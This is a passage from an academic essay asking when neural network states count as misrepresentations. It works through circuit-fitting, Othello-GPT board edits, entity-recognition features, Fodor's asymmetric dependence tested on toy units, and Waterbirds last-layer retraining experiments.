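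In their hand-built network, the comparison of faces corresponds to the two face units, and equal activations count as "same". Overwriting one unit so that the two differ corresponds to changing the result of the comparison to "different", and both changes lead to a different answer. The procedure's steps are harder to find in trained networks. In an earlier experiment that Geiger and colleagues describe, no grouping of units in a network trained on the game matched the steps. The researchers found them only after rotating the activation space, which let them work with directions instead of single units.

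A procedure can also fit a network almost perfectly. Imagine a larger version of the game with 20 facial expressions, which makes 400 ordered pairs, 20 of them matching. The network handles every pair correctly except a frown followed by a wink, which puts it in the state for "same". We can describe it with either of two circuits:

| | Pairs that count as "same" | Fits the network's state on | The frown and the wink |
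|---|---|---|---|
| Simple circuit | The 20 matching pairs | 399 of 400 pairs | The network misrepresents them as the same |
| Exact circuit | The 20 matching pairs, and a frown followed by a wink | 400 of 400 pairs | The network makes no error |

Strictly speaking, the network implements only the exact circuit, so its state is an error only if we are justified in preferring the simple circuit. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simplicity, prediction or correction by a larger system could justify that preference.

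Simplicity works well here because the exact circuit needs an extra clause for a single pair, but it works less well when the exception is easy to describe. The original game has only two expressions, smiling and not smiling. If one of the hand-built network's face units were stuck at 0, the network would treat an unsmiling face followed by a smiling one as a match. Its state would then mean "if the first face smiles, so does the second", which fits every case and is about as simple as "the faces match". "Large four-legged outline" is a similar rival to "horse", so simplicity alone doesn't show that the horse unit is wrong about the cow.

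We can test a claim about what an inner state represents by checking the predictions we make from it. Geiger and colleagues consider a child who succeeds at the game with shapes and faces. If the child is following the simple procedure, we would expect success with up and down arrows as well. If the child fails with arrows, we should conclude that the child's inner state represented sameness only within some narrower range. They also cite a study by Huang and others (2025), in which finding the steps of a procedure inside language models helped predict the models' answers to altered questions, such as one that gave a price in a different currency. We could test the horse unit on new photographs. If it also fires on a deer at dusk, we would have expected this if the unit represents an outline, but not if it represents horses, so prediction can count against the error reading.

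Whether a network gets corrected depends on what surrounds it. Nothing corrects a downloaded classifier with fixed weights and no feedback, so the only arguments for the simple circuit in such a network are simplicity and prediction.

### Can any procedure fit any network?

How well a procedure fits also depends on how freely researchers may translate activations into steps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied translations with no restriction. Their translations, called alignment maps, are reversible functions that turn a layer's activation vector into a list of new variables. To intervene on a step, a researcher applies the map, replaces one group of variables with the values from another input, and reverses the map to get a new activation vector. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of these swaps after which the network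 gives the answer that the procedure predicts.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then any network can be mapped to any algorithm under assumptions they consider reasonable. In Geiger and colleagues' rough summary, these assumptions are that the network gives the right outputs, that it is large enough to contain the algorithm, and that its layers lose almost no information. A sufficiently complicated map can then be used to identify which input produced an activation, assign the values the algorithm would have for that input, and find an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires.

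The experiments support the theorem. With non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues achieved over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights. They also tested language models on the task of working out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. Even models with random weights, which had never learned the task, reached 100%, as if they were following a procedure for it. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect fit. The complexity of the map may therefore help show how much of the structure comes from the network rather than the map.

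The theorem means that the same error could be attributed to different steps of a circuit. In one circuit, an inner step wrongly indicates a horse when the network sees the cow at night, and the last step uses that result. In another, the inner step correctly indicates no horse, but the last step has an exception for this case and outputs "horse" anyway. The two circuits give the same outputs, so with unrestricted maps both could fit the same network perfectly. We could not then tell from interventions whether the network misrepresents the cow or misuses a correct representation of it.

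Restricting the maps to linear functions avoids this result, but assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues argue that without the restriction, we have no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a step of a procedure non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store symbols this way. The linear restriction is therefore a reasonable working assumption for language models, but it does not define what a network can represent.

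Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem by accepting that a network implements every procedure that some map makes fit, but they deny that every such procedure explains what the network does. A contrived map can fit all the inputs used to build it and still not help with new ones. Their response seems right, but it means that the experiments don't support the claim that a network misrepresents something until the proposed procedure has also made successful predictions about new inputs.

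### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

The board game Othello provides a clearer standard of error than photographs of animals, because the rules determine the colour of every disc. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 by 8 board. A new disc flips any unbroken line of opposing discs between it and another disc of its own colour, and a move that flips nothing is illegal. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes Othello-GPT, an eight-layer model that learned to predict legal moves, not good ones.

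Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that the network can't just be retrieving memorised sequences. At its best, 99.99% of its moves were legal. After the researchers retrained it on data that lacked a quarter of the game tree, 99.98% of its moves were still legal on games from the full tree. The original study, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), concluded that the network maintains a representation of the board and uses it to produce moves. The most direct evidence that the network uses this representation is that editing the board state in the activations changed the predicted moves.

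Suppose Black opens a game of Othello by playing D3, which flips the white disc on D4 to black. White can now legally play C3, C5 or E3. If a researcher edits the activations so that D4 reads as white, and the network uses this state to find legal moves, then C3 should become unlikely, while D2, D6 and F4 should become likely. Random damage to the activations would be very unlikely to produce this specific pattern.

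The edit also deliberately creates a misrepresentation, since the activations now represent D4 as white although the moves have made it black. If the network behaves as predicted, it meets Harding's third criterion. But the edit doesn't determine exactly what the activations represent. On White's turn, a black disc is also an opponent's disc, so the edit can be described as changing "black" to "white" or "opponent's" to "mine", and both descriptions predict the same new moves. To choose between them, a researcher could check whether the state representing the disc changes when the turn passes but the disc keeps its colour. The state should change if it means "opponent's" and stay the same if it means "black".

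Errors that occur without editing are harder to identify. The probes in the original study misread 1.7% of squares, or about one per board, yet only about one move in 10,000 was illegal. Most of the misread squares therefore had no visible effect. Some may have been irrelevant to the next move, and in other cases later layers may have decoded the activations more accurately than the probe did. The number of probe errors would therefore be a poor estimate of the number of network errors. It would be better to collect the illegal moves, edit the activations to correct any square the probe misreads, and check whether the network then chooses a legal move. The researcher wouldn't have to invent a task for this test, because the network was trained to predict legal moves and the rules determine which moves are legal.

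Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all seven had learned the board layout, using very similar features. This makes it less likely that the original result was an accident of one network. But similar features could contain similar errors, so their agreement doesn't show that the models represent the board correctly.

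### When a model fails to notice that it doesn't know

Language models sometimes invent facts about unfamiliar people or things. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to link this to directions in activation space that register whether the model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Steering the model with these directions could make it refuse questions about known entities, or invent attributes of unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused.

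Suppose someone asks a chatbot where a non-existent footballer was born. The feature for known entities activates, and the chatbot names a town. On the error reading, the feature falsely represents that the model can recall facts about this person. On the tracking reading, it represents that the name looks familiar, which may be true if the name resembles those of several real players. Switching the feature off might make the chatbot say that it doesn't know, but that wouldn't favor either reading, since both predict it.

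This case has one advantage over the horse unit, which is that researchers can measure whether a model recalls facts about someone by asking it, without relying on an annotator's label. They could look for names that are common in the training text but have few facts attached to them, such as those of people who appear only in author lists. If the feature fires as strongly on these names as on famous ones, it is probably tracking familiarity. If it mostly stays inactive and fires only occasionally, those firings are more plausibly errors.

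The steering results show that activity along these directions can cause an invented answer, but not how many invented answers in ordinary use have this cause. To find out, researchers would have to collect such answers, check whether the feature was active, and see whether switching it off made the model decline to answer.

The same firing could have become an error when the model, first trained only to predict text, was trained to be a chatbot. The autoencoders were trained on the earlier base model, yet the directions they found also affected the chatbot's refusals. The researchers suggest that the later training repurposed an existing mechanism. A refusal is better for a chatbot, but naming some town may be a better continuation for a model that only predicts text, because web pages about footballers rarely say that the writer doesn't know where they were born.

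### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, agree with Harding that nothing can represent unless it can misrepresent, but they describe a different test from Harding's third criterion. The researcher takes activations that carry information about a property and patches them into a run on an input without that information. The activations pass if this predictably makes the model more likely to treat the input as having the property.

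This test is easier to pass than Harding's and shows less. If a researcher copies the horse unit's activation from a run on a photograph of a horse into a run on a photograph of an empty field, the network may well answer "horse". But the empty field contains no horse, no cow at night and no large four-legged outline, so that answer would be a mistake whichever of these the unit represents. The test shows that someone can induce an error, but not that the unit's ordinary response to the cow is an error, and it adds little to the finding that the network uses the activation.

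Yetman rejects the criterion and gives four jointly sufficient conditions for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind the behaviour. None of these conditions involves error. Yetman also objects to tying correct representation to success and misrepresentation to failure. Someone who always holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while someone whose map is right only about the highways will do perfectly well by driving only on highways. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state even though nobody can know something false.

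The maps show that accuracy alone doesn't explain success, which is a good reason not to equate a wrong output with a wrong inner state, but not that a representation could be incapable of error. The second map is useful as an example only because it is wrong about most streets. The point about knowledge is stronger, but a defender of the criterion can reply that the belief involved is the kind of state that could have been false, though it wouldn't then have counted as knowledge.

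Yetman also asks a different question, whether language models use representations at all, and remains neutral about what they represent. That neutrality is reasonable if the rival view is that models only look up memorised answers. It is less helpful for the night cow, because the horse unit could meet Yetman's conditions for both "horse" and "outline", and the firing is an error only if the unit represents "horse".

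Egan goes further in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* and denies that content is an essential property of a state. On this view, the scientific explanation of a capacity describes the function that a mechanism computes, how it computes it, and how its states normally correlate with things in the environment. Content is a "gloss", an informal description that theorists add for their own purposes, such as dividing a mechanism's runs into accurate ones and mistakes. A state is therefore right or wrong only relative to a gloss. For the frog that snaps at flies, Egan says a theorist may choose "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", depending on whether the aim is to explain the frog's place in its environment, its survival or the workings of its prey-catching mechanism.

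For the horse unit, the scientific explanation would include the activation of 8.2, the weight of 0.52 and the unit's record on horses and cows. "Horse" would be a useful gloss for someone who wants to count horses, and "outline" for someone who wants to repair the later layers. This view fits Harding's tests well, since their results also depend on a task and a property that the researcher chooses. The results still aren't arbitrary, because once a researcher has chosen the gloss and the task, whether an intervention improves the output is a matter of fact.

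Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, think Egan's realism about vehicles and pragmatism about content are in tension. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's standard for when content would be part of a scientific explanation but argues that some research meets it. The standard requires that scientists distinguish states partly by their content, and that this content depend on a natural relation instead of the theorist's convenience. Heemskerk's example is a 2017 study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao, in which he argues that the content depends on what the system itself can discriminate and decode.

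A network's capacities to discriminate and decode are also measurable facts about it, so this approach could leave less to the researcher's choice. For the horse unit, though, the two capacities seem to support different contents. The unit doesn't discriminate between horses and cows at night, which favours the outline or the disjunction, but the later layers decode its activation as "horse" in both cases.

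## Can asymmetric dependence be tested on a trained network?

On Fodor's theory, the content of a state depends on what would happen if one of its causes stopped producing it. Philosophers can only imagine this for a human thought, but a researcher can change a network's weights and run the same photographs through it again. No one appears to have published a direct test of asymmetric dependence on a trained network, but we can work out what one would involve, and several published experiments include parts of it.

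### From conditions to measurements

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the horse unit's response to cows at night depends on its response to horses. The researcher needs photographs of both and a list of permitted changes to the network. The procedure is:

1. Look for permitted changes that stop horses from activating the unit, and measure how often cows at night still activate it after each one.
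2. Reverse the roles. Look for permitted changes that stop cows at night, and measure how often horses still activate the unit.
3. Compare the two sets of results.

| Can a change stop horses alone? | Can a change stop cows at night alone? | Dependence | Content on Fodor's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The cow link depends on the horse link | Horse |
| Yes | No | The horse link depends on the cow link | Cow at night |
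| No | No | Each link depends on the other | Neither animal alone |
| Yes | Yes | Neither link depends on the other | Horse or cow at night |

Only the first row supports interpreting the unit's response to the night cow as an error. Fodor's conditions also cover everything else that activates the unit, so the researcher would have to repeat the procedure for deer at dusk, wooden horses and so on.

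The researcher has to change the network rather than the photographs, because Fodor asks what the unit would do if horses were present but had no effect on it. Erasing a horse from a picture only shows what the unit does when no horse is present, which a photograph of a cow at night already shows.

The change also has to take effect immediately, since Fodor's conditions concern present laws, not how they arose. Overwriting a weight meets this requirement, but retraining may not, because the network can learn new links while it loses the old ones.

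### A unit with two cues

We can try the procedure on an invented network small enough to work through by hand. One detector outputs m = 1 if the photograph shows a mane and 0 if it doesn't. Another outputs s = 1 if there is a horse-like silhouette and 0 if there isn't. The horse unit fires if

wₘm + wₛs ≥ 1

where both weights, wₘ and wₛ, are 1. Horses show a mane and a silhouette, so their sum is 2. Cows at night show only the silhouette, so their sum is 1, which is just enough. To cut a cue's link to the unit, the researcher sets its weight to 0.

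| Change | Sum for a horse | Sum for a cow at night | What still activates the unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | Both |
| Cut the mane | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Cut the silhouette | 1 | 0 | Horses only |
| Cut both | 0 | 0 | Neither |

Horses show every cue that cows at night show, and one more. As a result, one cut stops the unit's response to cows but not to horses, while any cut that stops its response to horses also stops its response to cows. The dependence is therefore asymmetric, and the unit's response to the cow is an error.

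For this unit, "horse" also has an advantage over "horse-like silhouette", which it didn't have when the unit responded to an outline alone. A wooden horse without a mane shows only the silhouette, so cutting that cue stops the response to wooden horses but not to real ones. Cutting stops the response to real horses only if it removes both cues, and that stops the response to wooden ones too. The same reasoning counts against "mane" but not against "mane or silhouette", which is true of everything that activates the unit.

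Units that fire on the same horses and cows can give different results when tested for asymmetric dependence if their wiring differs. If a unit responds only to silhouettes, cutting that input stops its responses to both animals, and no change to the input stops just one. Its links to horses and cows therefore depend on each other, as with the two minerals that people called jade. Now suppose that cows at night have ear tags that reflect the camera's flash, and that a unit responds to manes and ear tags but not silhouettes. Cutting the mane input stops only its response to horses, and cutting the tag input stops only its response to cows, so neither link depends on the other. By Fodor's conditions, this unit represents "horse or cow at night" and makes no error about either.

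The procedure can therefore distinguish units that no measure of correlation on those photographs could, but it can also give a strange result. Suppose a unit takes silhouettes and ear tags as inputs, both with a weight of 1. A horse gives it a sum of 1, and a cow at night gives it a sum of 2. Cutting the silhouette input stops only the unit's response to horses, and no cut stops only its response to cows. By the earlier reasoning, the unit represents cows at night, and its response to every one of the 400 horses in the test set is an error. That is hard to accept if the later layers use the unit to output "horse" and training rewarded them for doing so. On Millikan's theory, the unit would represent horses, because the later layers rely on it to detect them. The procedure picks out the animal that gives the unit more cues, which may not be the animal that the rest of the network relies on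 it to detect.

### Which changes should count?

A researcher can also break a link by changing a weight instead of cutting it. If the researcher sets the mane weight of the original unit to −1, a horse's sum falls to 0 while a cow's stays at 1, so only cows activate the unit. If we permit this change, either link can break without the other, and the unit's content becomes "horse or cow at night". Whether the unit makes an error therefore depends on which changes we permit.

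*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes setting a neuron to zero as a hard intervention, and replacing the calculation of a group of units with a different one as a soft intervention. Cutting the silhouette is a hard intervention, because it has the same effect as holding its detector at 0. Reversing the mane weight is a soft one, because the unit still receives the mane signal but responds to it in the opposite way. Geiger and colleagues define an even wider class, which includes any operation that turns one causal model into another, such as replacing one kind of logic gate with another or connecting a gate to new inputs. If researchers may rewrite the horse unit that freely, they can break either link without breaking the other whenever some signal in the network distinguishes the two animals, so hardly any link would depend on another.

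A better rule would limit the changes without mentioning horses. One candidate permits only interchange interventions, which set a unit to a value it would take on some other input. In the invented network, each detector can then only be set to 0 or 1. Whichever detectors the researcher fixes, a horse's sum is never lower than a cow's, so no interchange intervention can stop horses from activating the unit without also stopping cows. The dependence is asymmetric under this rule, and the rule doesn't presuppose what the unit represents. But it excludes changes to the weights, and a defender of Fodor would have to explain why. The weights make the unit respond to manes and silhouettes, so changing them seems a legitimate way to break a link.

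### Measuring the smallest change

Another approach is to allow any change to the weights and compare how large the changes are. This fits the version of Fodor's theory that depends on which possible situation is nearest to the actual one.

In the original unit, a cow at night only just reaches the threshold. Lowering the silhouette weight even slightly makes the unit stop responding to cows, while it still responds to horses. To make it stop responding to horses alone, a researcher must keep the silhouette weight at 1 or above and bring the total below 1, which means lowering the mane weight by just over 1, to a negative value. The situation in which only cows are lost is therefore much nearer to the original, which supports the error reading. The result is also graded, so a researcher could report how much larger a change it takes to lose one animal than the other.

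But the size of a weight change depends partly on how the network happens to scale its signals. Suppose that the silhouette weight is 1.5, so that cows at night put the unit well above its threshold. If the researcher changes one weight at a time, it takes a change of just over 0.5 to stop the unit responding to cows but not horses, and just over 1.5 to stop it responding to horses but not cows. Now suppose that the mane detector outputs 10 instead of 1 and that its weight is 0.1 instead of 1. Every photograph gives the unit the same sum as before, so its responses are unchanged, but losing only the horses now takes a change of just over 0.15, which is less than the change needed to lose only the cows.

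Measuring each change as a proportion of the weight removes this problem. To make the unit stop responding to cows but still respond to horses, the silhouette weight must change by just over a third. To make it stop responding to horses but still respond to cows, the mane weight must change by just over 150%, however the mane detector scales its output. The same measure helps with the earlier objection that a unit could come to respond only in darkness, and so to cows at night but not to horses in daylight. If the unit receives a daylight signal of 1 through a weight of 0.01, that weight would have to fall below −1.5, a change of more than 150 times its own size.

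This repair is reasonable, but it comes from the mathematics of networks and not from Fodor's theory. It may also be less decisive in a large network. A real unit can receive signals from thousands of earlier units, many of which respond slightly differently to horses and to cows at night. Small changes to many weights can add up, as small changes to pixels do in adversarial examples, so it might be easy to remove the unit's response to either animal while keeping its response to the other. If the researcher fits a change closely to the test photographs, it might not have the same effect on new ones.

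### Pixels and the proximal stimulus

"Mane or silhouette" survived the procedure because everything that activates the invented unit has one or the other. In a real image network, the corresponding rival is the whole set of pixel arrays that activate the unit. Fodor's defence against rivals of this kind was that no list of the patterns that lead someone to think of a cow could ever be complete. But a network's input has a fixed format, so the number of possible images is finite. A 224-by-224 image consists of 150,528 numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows 256 to the power of 150,528 images, a number with more than 362,000 digits. The weights determine exactly which of these images activate the unit, so they define a complete list, even though nobody could write it out.

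As with dogs and patterns of light, the horse link depends on the array link and not the other way round, because the arrays would still activate the unit if horses came to look different. The researcher could exclude changes outside the network, such as a change in how horses look. But the weights act only on pixel values, so a horse activates the unit if and only if the array it produces does. Changes inside the network would therefore break both links or neither, and neither link would depend asymmetrically on the other. "Horse" would be favoured only if some change broke the array link but left the horse link intact. No such change exists, because horses can activate the unit only through the arrays they produce. So although the choice of permitted changes decided whether the invented unit was wrong about cows, no choice would favour "horse" over the pixels.

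A network that also accepts text has more possible inputs, but the text normally has a maximum length, so the set of inputs is still finite. An animal is in a better position, at least on Fodor's account, because new beliefs can always give it new ways to recognise a cow.

The researcher can exclude pixel arrays by stipulation and still learn whether the unit's response to cows at night depends on its response to horses. Given a list of permitted changes, whether it does is a fact about the network's wiring. The objection is to inferring from such a dependence that the unit represents horses.

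### Birds and their backgrounds

The experiments that come closest to the procedure use an image dataset called Waterbirds. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes its images as birds cut out of one set of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds from another. The network must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, but in the test set each kind of bird appears equally often on both. When a network classifies a landbird on a lake as a waterbird, the case is much like that of the cow at night.

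Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on several versions of these pictures. They also reversed the task, so that networks had to name the background and the bird was the spurious cue. The table gives the worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that a network handles worst. When a picture shows only the bird or only the background, the groups are the two classes.

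| Training pictures in which bird and background match | Naming the bird: full picture | Naming the bird: bird on plain grey | Naming the background: full picture | Naming the background: background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% | 77.4% | 93.1% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% | 36.1% | 92.7% |

Even networks trained without mismatched pictures recognised birds very well when the background was removed. They had learned to respond to the bird, but a conflicting background often outweighed it. The reversed task gave almost the same pattern, so networks don't always rely more on the background.

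These results come from changing the pictures, so they don't show whether one link depends on the other. Kirichenko and colleagues also made a more useful measurement. For each test picture, they compared a network's score for the whole picture with its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The sum of the two separate scores closely approximated the score for the whole. They concluded that the network processes the two cues almost independently and adds the results in its last layer.

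The wiring resembles that of the unit that responds to manes and ear tags. If the two contributions are separate, a researcher could presumably remove either one without the other, so neither link depends on the other. Under Fodor's conditions, the output "waterbird" would then have disjunctive content, something like "waterbird or watery background", and would be correct for a landbird on a lake. According to the benchmark's labels, that output is an error. As with the copyright tag, the labels give a better account of what the output stands for than Fodor's conditions do.

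Kirichenko and colleagues also replaced the network's last layer, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. They trained the new layer on about 500 pictures in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted to match the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background had helped the network classify the matched pictures. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes this kind of retraining as the state of the art for reducing reliance on spurious cues.

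This is roughly half of the procedure, since the background lost much of its effect while the bird kept its own. The other half would be to retrain the last layer of the same network so that the bird lost its effect and the background kept its own. The reversed task doesn't do this, because it used separately trained networks.

### Retraining can create a link

Retraining a last layer can add links as well as cut them, because the new layer is in effect a probe that the researcher has installed as the output. It can connect the output to any property that it can decode from the activations, even one the old output did not respond to.

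Another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues illustrates this, using pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a 7 or 9 in the bottom half. The label depended on the bottom digit, but in one training set the top digit always matched it. Networks trained on this set scored 0% on the worst group of mismatched pictures, so their output on those pictures followed the top digit. A new last layer trained on balanced pictures reached 99% on the worst group. The researchers then took a network that had learned from the top digits alone and retrained its last layer on pictures with both halves. It reached 92.5%, although its original training had not involved the bottom digits. A link that appears after retraining is therefore poor evidence that the original network had one.

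Something similar may have happened with the birds. The Waterbirds networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, before they saw any of the pasted pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network with only that earlier training, fitted a new last layer, and got a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%. When they trained a network on Waterbirds from scratch, retraining its last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%.

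In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) later examined reports that retraining helps even when the new pictures are as unbalanced as the old ones. They varied the ratio of mismatched to matched examples from 0.05 to 1 in both stages of training, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining brought significant gains only when the second set was better balanced than the first. They concluded that better balance is the main reason the method works, and that some versions that seem not to need balanced data balance it indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples the first network got wrong.

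The researcher's choice of pictures and labels largely determines which link remains after retraining. Balanced pictures separate the bird from the background, and labels that name the bird teach the new layer to use it. If the researcher had labelled the same pictures by background, the new layer would presumably have learned to use the background instead. Retraining therefore can't show which link is more basic in Fodor's sense, because the researcher decides which to keep before the experiment starts.

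Retraining only the last layer also leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so if the horse unit is in one of them, it will respond to the cow at night as it did before. Kirichenko and colleagues found signs of this limit using pictures in which an object's shape suggests one class and its texture another. A standard ImageNet network classified them by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%.

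Adversarial training changes the earlier layers. The results Reznik and colleagues listed for robust classifiers suggest that ordinary objects can keep most of their effect on a network when small perturbations have lost much of theirs. Conversely, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on relabelled photographs, and it learned to recognise many ordinary images from patterns in the perturbations. Together, these results suggest that neither effect depends on the other. But they come from different networks with different weights, and Fodor's conditions concern the causes of a single state. A unit in one network may have no counterpart in another.

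### When erasing a concept leaves its effects

Concept erasure, which removes the information about one property from a layer's activations, is closer to the kind of cut the procedure needs. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) uses it, but the study is based on Fodor's 1998 conditions for what a concept has to be, which don't include asymmetric dependence. Those conditions require, among other things, that concepts apply to things in the world, combine to form other concepts, and act as causes and effects in the mind.

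Lovering and Pavlick made simple pictures in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. A "dax", for instance, had smooth ovals in a horizontal row. They tested five image networks, three of which had earlier training on other images, and fitted a linear classifier to each network's activations to name the class. There were four tests:

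- Does the classifier give the right name when a single property of the picture changes? It did so about 98% of the time.
- Can a probe trained on some classes recognise the same property in classes it hasn't seen? The networks did well when the probe had learned from many classes, and reached about 75% when it had learned from only one class per property.
- After the researchers erase one property, can probes still read the others? In most cases they could, and they could no longer read the erased one.
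- Does erasing a property stop the classifier from using it? All five networks failed this test.

After the researchers erased the layout, for example, the classifier should have had to guess among three layouts and been right about 33% of the time, but its accuracy stayed far above that. When they repeated the erasure to remove more information, the classifier got worse at identifying every property, including those they wanted to keep.

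Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the classifier relied on a different part of the activations than the probes did. The network might, for example, encode "horizontal ovals" as a unit, in addition to "horizontal" and "oval". They also point out that the erasure method may be at fault, since it removes only information that a linear probe can read, and their main results come from applying it once.

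Either explanation would complicate a test of asymmetric dependence. Suppose a researcher tries to erase the silhouette from the layer before the horse unit, can no longer detect it with a probe, and finds that cows at night still activate the unit. This wouldn't show that the cow link is independent of the silhouette, because the unit might still be receiving the silhouette in a form that the probe couldn't read.

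A better check is to test the unit itself by adding a horse-like silhouette to photographs of empty fields after the supposed cut. If the unit's activation still rises, the silhouette still has an effect, whatever the probe indicates. The researcher could first try the whole procedure on small networks with known wiring, such as the invented units that respond to manes, silhouettes and ear tags, to see whether it gives the expected result for each. In a trained network, the researcher could then use half of the photographs to find the smallest proportional changes that stop only horses, or only cows at night, from activating the unit, and use the other half to check whether those changes have the same effects.

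Suppose a unit responds to horses and to cows at night. If removing only its response to horses regularly took a much larger change to the network than removing only its response to cows at night, we would have some evidence against "horse or cow at night" as the unit's content. "Mane or silhouette" would fit the same result, so the researcher would also need pictures that separate horses from their cues, such as a donkey wearing a false mane.
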